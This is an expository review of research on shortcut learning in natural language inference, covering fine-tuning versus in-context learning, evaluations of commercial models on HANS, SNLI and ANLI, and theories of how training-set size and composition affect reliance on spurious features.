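Many papers use the term *in-context learning* for few-shot use, where the input contains solved examples. Several studies had found it more robust than fine-tuning, but they usually compared a very large model using in-context learning with a much smaller fine-tuned one. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same models and the same number of examples.

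They used seven OPT models, decoders with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. For each method, they drew ten random sets of 16 examples from MultiNLI, after removing the neutral pairs so that only two labels remained. They tested the models on the lexical overlap part of HANS, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Accuracy can change a great deal during fine-tuning, so the researchers also had to decide which stage of each training run to keep. They tried choosing the stage with the best MultiNLI accuracy and the one with the best HANS accuracy. The paper gives the fine-tuning results as differences from in-context learning, so the averages below are approximate:

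| OPT model | In-context learning | Fine-tuned, best MultiNLI stage | Fine-tuned, best HANS stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 billion | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 6.7 billion | 51% | 60% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| 30 billion | 57% | 57% | 67% |

Fine-tuning and in-context learning both improved with model size, and fine-tuning did at least as well as in-context learning at every size shown. Large models may therefore have outperformed small fine-tuned ones in earlier studies because of their size rather than in-context learning.

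Choosing the stage by HANS accuracy requires labelled examples of the problem the model is supposed to avoid, but Mosbach and colleagues found that a few are enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 random HANS examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full test.

They describe many large fine-tuned models as being at least as accurate out of distribution as in domain. This is partly because the in-domain accuracy was low. When the 30-billion-parameter model scored about 67% on HANS, it scored only about 61% on MultiNLI, where always giving the more common label would score 51%.

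Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their examples. With in-context learning, the largest model's HANS accuracy averaged 56.7%, but its best run reached 72.3%, and only four of the ten runs did well. Some fine-tuning runs changed abruptly partway through. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, another family of decoders, using examples from the RTE challenge data. Larger models again did better, and fine-tuning beat in-context learning by about eight points at 6.9 billion parameters and six at 12 billion, but not at 2.8 billion.

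Mosbach and colleagues found that the effect of more data depended on the model. As they increased the number of fine-tuning examples to 128, the smallest OPT models improved on MultiNLI but not on HANS, while the larger ones improved on both. They suggest that HANS accuracy fell in Utama and colleagues' experiments because the model had only about 350 million parameters.

But model size does not make up for a lack of labelled data. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large averaged about 91% on the lexical overlap pairs after one pass through all of MultiNLI. The largest OPT model, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, reached only 57% to 67% with 16 examples. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, but such a large gap makes it unlikely that model choice always matters more than the amount of task data.

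### Large language models fine-tuned on SNLI

Stacey and colleagues (2025, revised in January 2026) tested three commercial language models that customers can fine-tune but not otherwise modify. They trained GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R on 10,000 SNLI pairs each. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the full SNLI training set, about 55 times as large.

They divided the out-of-distribution tests into two groups, according to whether the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%. The challenging group contains:

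- the three rounds of ANLI, whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that fooled strong models;
- WANLI, built from examples similar to difficult ones in existing data;
- COPA-NLI, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third;
- the part of INLI where the premise implies the hypothesis without stating it.

The standard group contains MultiNLI, SciTail, the rest of INLI, and FEVER-NLI, a fact-checking dataset. The fine-tuned language models' scores are averages of five runs:

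| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Challenging datasets | Standard datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa, larger | about 550,000 | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
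| DeBERTa, larger | about 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |

The fine-tuned Gemini model and RoBERTa have almost identical SNLI accuracy, so the differences between their scores on other datasets measure effective robustness. Gemini's accuracy is 23 points higher on the challenging datasets and more than four points higher on the standard ones. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness.

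#### Where the advantage comes from

GPT-4o-mini and DeBERTa are about equal on the standard datasets. GPT-4o-mini is 11 points ahead on the challenging ones, but about 70% of this lead comes from ANLI. ANLI may be especially hard for encoders such as DeBERTa, because its annotators had to write examples that fooled the encoders of 2020. On WANLI, DeBERTa scored slightly higher, with 61.6% to GPT-4o-mini's 60.6%.

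Gemini's lead is broader. It scored 75.8% on COPA-NLI, while DeBERTa scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But on WANLI, Gemini was also only one point ahead.

#### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning raised SNLI accuracy for both models tested before and after, but lowered accuracy on the challenging datasets by about 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. This resembles Utama and colleagues' result for RoBERTa. However, before fine-tuning, the models received three solved examples with written reasoning. The researchers did not train them to write out their reasoning, so some of the loss may come from answering directly.

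Labelling conventions could also have contributed. Gemini's accuracy fell most on the implied entailments in INLI, from 85.1% to 58.8%. SNLI's workers wrote entailed hypotheses that were definitely true, so a model trained on SNLI may learn to reject conclusions that are only implied. That would lower its INLI score even if it used no shortcut.

Changing the number of SNLI examples had much less effect on the challenging datasets. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores:

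| SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Challenging datasets | Standard datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 59.7% | 81.0% |
| 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| 20,000 | 92.8% | 59.6% | 79.2% |

Most of the decline on the standard datasets comes from SciTail, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 69.7%. As in the earlier experiment with RoBERTa, most of the damage could have happened early, in this case before 5,000 examples. The study did not test smaller samples or the full SNLI training set.

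### Better training examples for the same model

Fine-tuning a commercial model on 10,000 examples cost about $5 for GPT-4o-mini, and the cost rises with the number of examples. Stacey and colleagues therefore looked for ways to improve the training set without enlarging it. The most successful selection method was *uncertainty sampling*:

1. Fine-tune the model on 10,000 random SNLI pairs.
2. Use it to predict the labels of another 10,000 pairs, and calculate the entropy of each prediction.
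3. Take the 500 pairs with the highest entropy for each label.
4. Put them in place of 500 random pairs with the same label in the original sample, and fine-tune a new model on the result.

The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ,

where *p*ₗ is the probability of label *l*. It is low when the model strongly prefers one label and high when it is undecided. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.

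Over five runs, replacing these 1,500 pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the challenging datasets from 59.6% to 61.1%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Over 20 runs, the gain was smaller but significant, from 59.6% to 60.5%. About four fifths of that gain came from COPA-NLI alone, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement.

Uncertain examples are more often mislabelled. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs from each source and disagreed with 24% of the labels in the uncertain sample, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data. The researcher disagreed with 54% of the labels on pairs that the first model had misclassified, and training on such pairs did not improve accuracy on the challenging datasets. Replacing more than 1,500 pairs with uncertain ones gave no further gain on those datasets.

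#### Long and complex synthetic examples

The researchers also had language models write replacement examples. Short, simple examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the standard datasets from 79.6% to 83.3%, but lowered it slightly on the challenging ones. To make the examples harder, they asked for four-sentence premises and for hypotheses that depended on more than one part of the premise, such as a hypothesis that contradicted one sentence while mentioning something from another. The model then labelled every pair eight times, and they kept only the pairs that received the same label each time.

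| Model | Training data | Challenging datasets | Standard datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI only | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | With long, complex examples | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SNLI only | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With long, complex examples | 68.7% | 83.5% |
| Command R | SNLI only | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Command R | With long, complex examples | 58.2% | 83.8% |

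Command R did not improve on the challenging datasets, possibly because it trained on examples written by GPT-4o-mini, while the other models trained on their own. Without the requirement for eight identical labels, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the challenging datasets was 58.6%, lower than with SNLI alone.

These gains are small compared with the differences between models. When fine-tuned on the same 10,000 SNLI pairs, Gemini scored more than six points higher than GPT-4o-mini on the challenging datasets, although it also made 13 passes through the data and GPT-4o-mini made only two. Even with the improved training sets, both models did worse on the challenging datasets than they did without fine-tuning.

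### Models tested in 2026

Commercial language models differ from DeBERTa in size, architecture and pretraining, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the models' pretraining data may have included some of the test sets. Their results therefore support choosing a newer model but do not show which of its properties accounts for the improvement.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on MultiNLI and ANLI without fine-tuning them. They then removed all the nouns from the test sentences. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" would become "Two are running through a". People often can't tell what follows from such a sentence, so a model that still gives the right label may be using superficial cues or remembering the example.

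They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (*s*′ − *c*) / (*s* − *c*),

where *s* is the original score, *s*′ is the score without nouns, and *c* is the score expected from guessing. RoBERTa's accuracy of 87.8% on MultiNLI and R of 72 correspond to about 73% accuracy without nouns. Removing nouns also made several language models favour one answer, so where possible the researchers corrected for this before calculating R.

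All the scores in this table date from November 2026:

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | R, MultiNLI | R, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63 | 29 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49 | 25 |
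| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43 | 38 |

The RoBERTa model in the ANLI columns is the larger version, fine-tuned on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI's own training data. It scored 19 points lower on ANLI than Qwen3.8-27B, which was not fine-tuned in this study. This strongly supports the view that the pretrained model can matter more than task data. But OLMo 3 7B scored lower than RoBERTa despite having about 20 times as many parameters, so a larger and newer model does not always score higher.

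The two OLMo models are a better test of the effect of size, because they had the same pretraining data. The larger one was ten points better on ANLI, the harder dataset, but almost equal on MultiNLI. With nouns removed from MultiNLI, it kept about the same share of its performance as the smaller one did, so its size did not make it noticeably less able to use whatever cues remained.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had the highest ANLI score and was the only one to perform nearly as well on ANLI as on MultiNLI. However, its scores come from 400 examples per task, and one model is not enough evidence to attribute the difference to reasoning.

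These results do not include HANS, on which an older encoder can still do poorly. *UNMASK* (August 2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts, reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller BERT model gave 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. Combining the new method with product of experts raised the overall score to 63.8%, about ten points less than Tu and colleagues obtained with longer but otherwise ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller RoBERTa model.

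### Exposure to the test data

OLMo 3 7B's zero-shot accuracy on MultiNLI is slightly higher than that of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, which suggests MultiNLI may have been in its pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the previous version, for 13-word sequences from the test examples. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses in both datasets, so the matches included much of ANLI's source text but few complete test examples.

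If memorization explained the scores without nouns, the models should have lost less accuracy on examples whose premises were in the data. The researchers compared premises found in the data with other premises 80 times. Seven comparisons showed statistically significant differences, in both directions, when about four would be expected by chance. But the search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies, and the pretraining data of most of the other models are not public.

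The researchers therefore wrote new test pairs that none of the models could have seen. They took premises from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The table gives the range of scores across the models:

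| Measure | MultiNLI style (168 pairs) | Without known cues (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| R without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs. With only nouns and verbs left, the seven models tested that way kept less of their performance on those pairs. We would expect this if the models were using cues such as "not" and "never", which are neither nouns nor verbs. The pairs were new, so memorization of the test set cannot explain the result.

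The models' high accuracy on complete sentences without known cues shows that they do not need these cues for simple pairs. It does not show how they would do on harder pairs, because the researchers kept only pairs for which the volunteers' labels agreed with the intended label. Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, so cues may not account for the whole difference between the two styles.

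## Why studies of training-set size disagree

Utama and colleagues found that HANS accuracy fell as models trained on more MultiNLI examples. Tu and colleagues trained the same models on the whole dataset and obtained much higher HANS scores. These results are compatible because they cover different ranges of training-set size:

| Model | No labelled examples | 1,536 examples | All 392,702 examples |
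|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 55.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| BERT, larger | 55.4% | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 58.1% | 49.9% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 62.6% | 54.8% | 77.1% |

The first two columns of scores come from Utama and colleagues and the last from Tu and colleagues. All four models got worse over the first 1,536 examples but did better with the full dataset than with no labelled examples. The rows are not true learning curves, because Utama and colleagues used prompts, while Tu and colleagues used a new output layer and up to 20 passes through the data.

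### The number and the share of counterexamples

A larger random sample contains more counterexamples, but their expected share stays the same. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full word overlap among MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or 0.185%. A random sample of *n* pairs should contain about 0.00185*n* of them, and the chance that it contains none is about (1 − 0.00185)ⁿ.

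| Sample size | Expected counterexamples | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.09 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 2.8 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 18.5 | almost 0% |
| 100,000 | 185 | almost 0% |

McCoy and colleagues counted more strictly and found 261 counterexamples. At that rate, a sample of 1,536 examples would contain one counterexample on average, and 36% of such samples would contain none.

This explains much of the fall and later rise in HANS accuracy, since Utama and colleagues' samples contain little or nothing that contradicts the shortcut.

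However, a lack of counterexamples does not explain how a model learns the shortcut from 48 examples. After training on 48 MultiNLI examples, Kavumba and colleagues' model labelled more than 90% of the non-entailed HANS pairs as entailment. Yet by McCoy and colleagues' counts, about 74% of random samples of that size contain no full-overlap pairs, entailed or not. The model may have generalised from pairs with partial overlap, or fine-tuning may have strengthened an association it already had from pretraining.

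The calculation also does not show how many counterexamples are enough. In Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' random samples, the smaller BERT model gained only one point on HANS as the expected number of counterexamples rose from 33 to 117. BERT-medium stayed near chance even with all 727. The number needed evidently depends on the model, and probably also on how closely the counterexamples resemble the test examples.

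### Experiments that separate size from composition

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, varied size and composition separately. They describe a training set by its size and two other properties. *Bias prevalence* is the share of examples that have a misleading feature, such as high word overlap. *Bias strength* is the share of those examples in which the feature points to the correct label. If the feature is right in *m* examples, wrong in *n* and absent from *k*, then

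prevalence = (*m* + *n*) / (*m* + *n* + *k*)

strength = *m* / (*m* + *n*).

The share of counterexamples in the whole dataset is prevalence × (1 − strength). In the main overlap experiment, the prevalence was 52% and the average strength 80%, so about 10% of the 245,000 training pairs, or roughly 25,000, were counterexamples. This is far more than 727 because Dranker and colleagues used a broader definition, counting any pair that a simple overlap classifier labelled wrongly with sufficient confidence.

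In another experiment, they put one of three artificial markers in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The marker matched the correct label in 80% of the training pairs, so about 110,000 of the 550,000 pairs were counterexamples. BERT scored 93.5% on a test with the same proportion of correct markers, but 79.2% on a test where every marker was wrong. A BERT model trained without markers scored 88.9% on the second test.

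Even 110,000 counterexamples were therefore not enough to stop BERT from using the markers. The markers were still useful because BERT was wrong on about 10% of ordinary test pairs without them, and a clue that is right 80% of the time helps with such uncertain cases. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove this benefit. Counterexamples should be more effective when the sentences alone determine the label, as in HANS.

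When Dranker and colleagues increased bias strength while keeping prevalence and training-set size fixed, models trained in the ordinary way became less accurate on counterexamples. This happened with the artificial markers, clues in the hypothesis and word overlap. The share of counterexamples therefore matters even when training-set size stays the same.

#### Invariant risk minimisation

The main purpose of the study was to test *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a training method that needs at least two groups of data in which the misleading feature is reliable to different degrees. Here it was right 70% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. IRM minimises

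Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)‖² ],

where *R*ₑ is the average loss in group *e*, Φ is the model and *w* is a scaling factor fixed at 1. The second term is a penalty that becomes large if changing *w* would reduce the loss in a group. A model that relies on the feature as if it were always 80% reliable could do better in one group by relying on it more, and in the other by relying on it less. The penalty discourages this and favours features that work equally well in both groups.

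Invariant risk minimization (IRM) had only a small benefit for real NLI biases. When the bias came from clues in SNLI hypotheses, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on examples where the clues pointed to the wrong label, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% where they pointed to the right one. When the bias was word overlap, IRM outperformed ordinary training only on the largest dataset tested, and some runs on reduced datasets ended near chance. Researchers who test only a small dataset could therefore reject a method that helps with a larger one.

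Dranker and colleagues changed one property at a time, so their results do not show whether additional data help more when counterexamples are common than when they are rare. No published NLI experiment appears to have varied training-set size at different proportions of counterexamples.

#### Balanced samples

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, changed the total size but kept the number of examples in the rarest group the same. They used the six MultiNLI groups defined by label and negation, of which the smallest has 1,521 examples. From each of the other groups they drew 1,521 examples at random, which reduced the training set from 206,175 to 9,126. They also compared other ways of using the data:

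| Training of BERT | Examples | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 206,175 | 67.6% |
| Labels balanced by removing examples | 205,866 | 64.9% |
| Groups balanced by removing examples | 9,126 | 68.9% |
| Groups balanced by sampling rare ones more often | 206,175 | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 206,175 | 78.0% |

Training on the balanced 4% of the data gave a score 1.3 points higher than ordinary training on all of it. That difference is too small to show that discarding data helped. Balancing only the labels removed just 309 examples but lowered the score by 2.7 points, which suggests how much scores can vary for other reasons.

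Balancing the data may have had two effects that cancelled out. It removes negation as a clue, since 76% of the negated hypotheses are contradictions in the full data and 33% are in the balanced sample. But it also removes 197,000 examples that could help the model learn the task. The group DRO result suggests that these examples are useful if the training method prevents the common groups from dominating.

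*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) changes the composition of a training set while keeping its size constant. It compares training on original film reviews with training on an equally large mixture of original and edited reviews. In one version of the experiment, the mixture raised accuracy on edited reviews from 61.5% to 80.3% but lowered it on original reviews from 81.6% to 68.9%.

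### How examples that fit the shortcut can do harm

Adding examples that fit a shortcut can make a model worse on counterexamples, even though the training set still contains counterexamples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains this for *overparameterised* models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example and so can follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

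Their mathematical model is a linear classifier with a core feature that reflects the true label, a spurious feature, and many noise features that let it memorise individual examples. Many settings of the weights would fit all the training data. Training favours the one with the smallest weights, and memorising examples requires larger weights.

A classifier that uses a reliable spurious feature has to memorise only the counterexamples. The sum of its squared weights can be as low as

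*a* + *b* *n*₋,

where *n*₋ is the number of counterexamples. If the core feature is noisier, a classifier that uses it instead has to memorise some fraction of all *n* training examples, so the sum is at least

*c* *n*.

Each added example that fits the shortcut increases the penalty for ignoring the shortcut but not the penalty for relying on it, so training favors the shortcut more. If the dataset grows with a fixed share of counterexamples, both penalties grow in proportion, so size alone should make little difference. Adding only counterexamples raises their share, so training favors the shortcut less.

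Sagawa and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large model can misclassify at least two thirds of the worst group, but their proof assumes that examples that fit the shortcut outnumber counterexamples by at least 2,000 to one. The ratio among MultiNLI's full-overlap pairs is about eight to one. In simulations with 3,000 examples and a ratio of nine to one, the largest models still had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best smaller model. When the groups were equally large, the larger models did better.

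The effect also occurred in recognising blond hair in photographs, where hair colour was correlated with gender. Large networks trained on all the data had a worst-group error of more than 60%, even though training gave each group equal weight. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

#### Does the theory apply to NLI?

In NLI, larger pretrained models usually do better on HANS, which seems to contradict this result. Synthetic experiments suggest that the effect of model size depends on the task. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) found that larger networks resisted a spurious correlation better when the correct rule was complicated but learnable. They resisted it less when the core features could not fully determine the label, especially if few training examples broke the correlation.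 NLI may include both situations, since grammar determines the labels of HANS pairs but some ordinary pairs are ambiguous.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) show in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that the harm also depends on how common extreme examples are. They analyse *maximum-margin* classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With only one feature, the boundary lies halfway between the most extreme examples of the two classes. The larger class's most extreme example tends to lie further out, which pushes the boundary towards the smaller class.

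Suppose the two classes have 10,000 and 100 examples, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their most extreme examples will typically be about 3.7 and 2.3 from their means, so the boundary will be about 0.70 from the correct position. With ten times as many examples in each class, the error shrinks to about 0.59. Adding data to both classes in the same proportion therefore helps a little here, while adding data only to the larger class increases the error. If the distributions have fixed limits, as uniform distributions do, the imbalance makes almost no difference.

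Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a more optimistic model of how data from different groups affect each other. They approximate a group's expected loss as

σ² *n*₉⁻ᵖ + τ² *n*⁻ᑫ + δ,

where *n*₉ is the number of examples from the group, *n* is the total, and the other values are constants. Since both powers are negative, examples from other groups can lower the loss or leave it unchanged but never raise it. This may be reasonable for groups that share useful patterns, but not if one group teaches a rule that fails on the other. The model also requires a minimum number of examples from each group, so it does not apply to NLI samples with few or no counterexamples.

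### Examples and training steps

A comparison of training sets of different sizes can keep either the number of passes or the number of weight updates the same. The table shows what each choice means for all of MultiNLI and a random sample of 63,390 pairs, with batches of 32:

| Training | Passes | Updates | Different counterexamples | Total uses of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 3 | 36,816 | 727 | 2,181 |
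| Sample, same number of passes | 3 | 5,943 | 117 | 352 |
| Sample, same number of updates | 18.6 | 36,816 | 117 | 2,181 |

Only a comparison of the first and third rows would isolate the effect of more varied examples, because the number of updates and the total uses of counterexamples would be the same in both.

In existing studies, both the amount of training and the size of the training set affected accuracy on HANS. Tu and colleagues found that more passes through the same data raised accuracy. Utama and colleagues found that training on a larger sample lowered accuracy when the number of updates was held equal.

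Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that duplicating training examples can by itself make neural networks rely more on a spurious feature. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the feature, although the duplication added no new images.

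All examples have a similar loss at the start of training, so the first updates follow the average correlation. If a spurious feature predicts the correct label with probability *p*, these updates increase its weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1. This is zero for *p* = 0.5 and 0.78 for *p* = 0.89, the reliability of full word overlap in MultiNLI. Later updates can reduce the weight relative to that of the true feature, but they become smaller as the loss falls.

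For linear classifiers, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence of the spurious feature relative to the true one is at most about

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / ln *t*

after training time *t*, apart from a constant factor. Increasing *t* from 100 to 10,000 only halves this limit. The result assumes that the true feature fully determines the label and that unlimited training would eliminate the shortcut. It may help to explain why HANS accuracy improves so slowly, although BERT is not a linear classifier.

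More training can also do harm. In a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, a model that sampled rare groups more often did well at first, but its worst-group accuracy declined as training continued. The model could use noise to memorise the rare examples, which does not help it classify new ones. Longer training therefore helps only if the model learns something general from the counterexamples.

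### What a model has to lose

With no labelled examples, the larger RoBERTa scored 62.6% on HANS and the smaller BERT scored 55.9%, where chance is 50%. After 1,536 examples, RoBERTa had fallen to 54.8% and BERT to just above 50%. BERT started closer to chance and had less room to fall, so its smaller decline does not mean that it resisted the shortcut better.

A model with a new, untrained output layer has no such advantage to lose. Utama and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa with such a layer. With very few examples, its predictions were random, and with more, it labelled almost all high-overlap pairs as entailment. The overall HANS score was about 50% in both cases, so it does not show this change.

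The choice of starting point can even reverse the conclusion about the full dataset. The smaller BERT model scored 55.9% without labelled examples. After training on all of MultiNLI, it scored 53.8% in the first HANS study but 62.5% when Tu and colleagues trained it for longer. Fine-tuning the same model on the same labelled data therefore seems harmful in one comparison and helpful in the other.

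Newer language models often perform better before fine-tuning, so their performance has more room to fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, got worse on Stacey and colleagues' challenging datasets after fine-tuning but still did much better than RoBERTa.

### The choice of test and measure

Studies can also disagree because they test different shortcuts. More MultiNLI data improved BERT's accuracy on HANS, which tests the overlap shortcut, but Idrissi and colleagues found that the additional data did not help with negation under ordinary training. These results are compatible, because counterexamples to the overlap shortcut may not help a model with negation.

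Even two tests of word overlap can give different results. On MultiNLI pairs where overlap was misleading, IRM raised BERT's average F1 for entailment and non-entailment from 62.7 to 64.1, but it did not improve BERT's accuracy on HANS. F1 combines the share of a label's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. HANS contains only pairs with high overlap, whereas Dranker and colleagues found that the MultiNLI gain came from entailed pairs with little overlap. Performance on non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with high overlap became slightly worse.

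Training-set size can affect raw accuracy and effective robustness differently. On a graph of HANS accuracy against MultiNLI accuracy, more training data moves BERT along its curve, but only a model with a higher curve has higher effective robustness.

More data can therefore improve HANS accuracy without making BERT more robust in this second sense. The claims that counterexamples help and that the pretrained model matters more can both be right if they refer to different measures.

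### What the four views predict

The views also differ on how reliance on a shortcut should change as a training set grows. All four are consistent with reliance falling when researchers add only counterexamples, so such experiments do little to distinguish them. Experiments with the other two kinds of growth distinguish them better.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' random samples support the view that counterexamples help when the training set grows and their share stays the same, but the number of updates probably changed along with the number of examples. The evidence on adding only examples that fit the shortcut is mixed. Zhang and Pavlick's artificially selected data greatly strengthened the overlap shortcut, while Idrissi and colleagues found little difference between balanced and full data. However, most of the extra examples in the full data contained no negation, so they did not directly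 support the negation shortcut.

The table gives the simplest version of each view and assumes that the number of updates stays the same:

| View | Total size grows at a fixed share | Only examples that fit the shortcut are added | Only counterexamples are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| More task data teaches the shortcut | Reliance rises, especially in small samples | Reliance rises | Reliance falls or stops rising |
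| More data supplies counterexamples | Reliance falls once there are enough counterexamples | Little change, because the number of counterexamples stays the same | Reliance falls |
| Composition matters more than size | Little change | Reliance rises | Reliance falls, even with a small addition |
| The pretrained model matters more | Change is small compared with differences between models | Reliance rises less in better pretrained models | Better pretrained models need fewer counterexamples |
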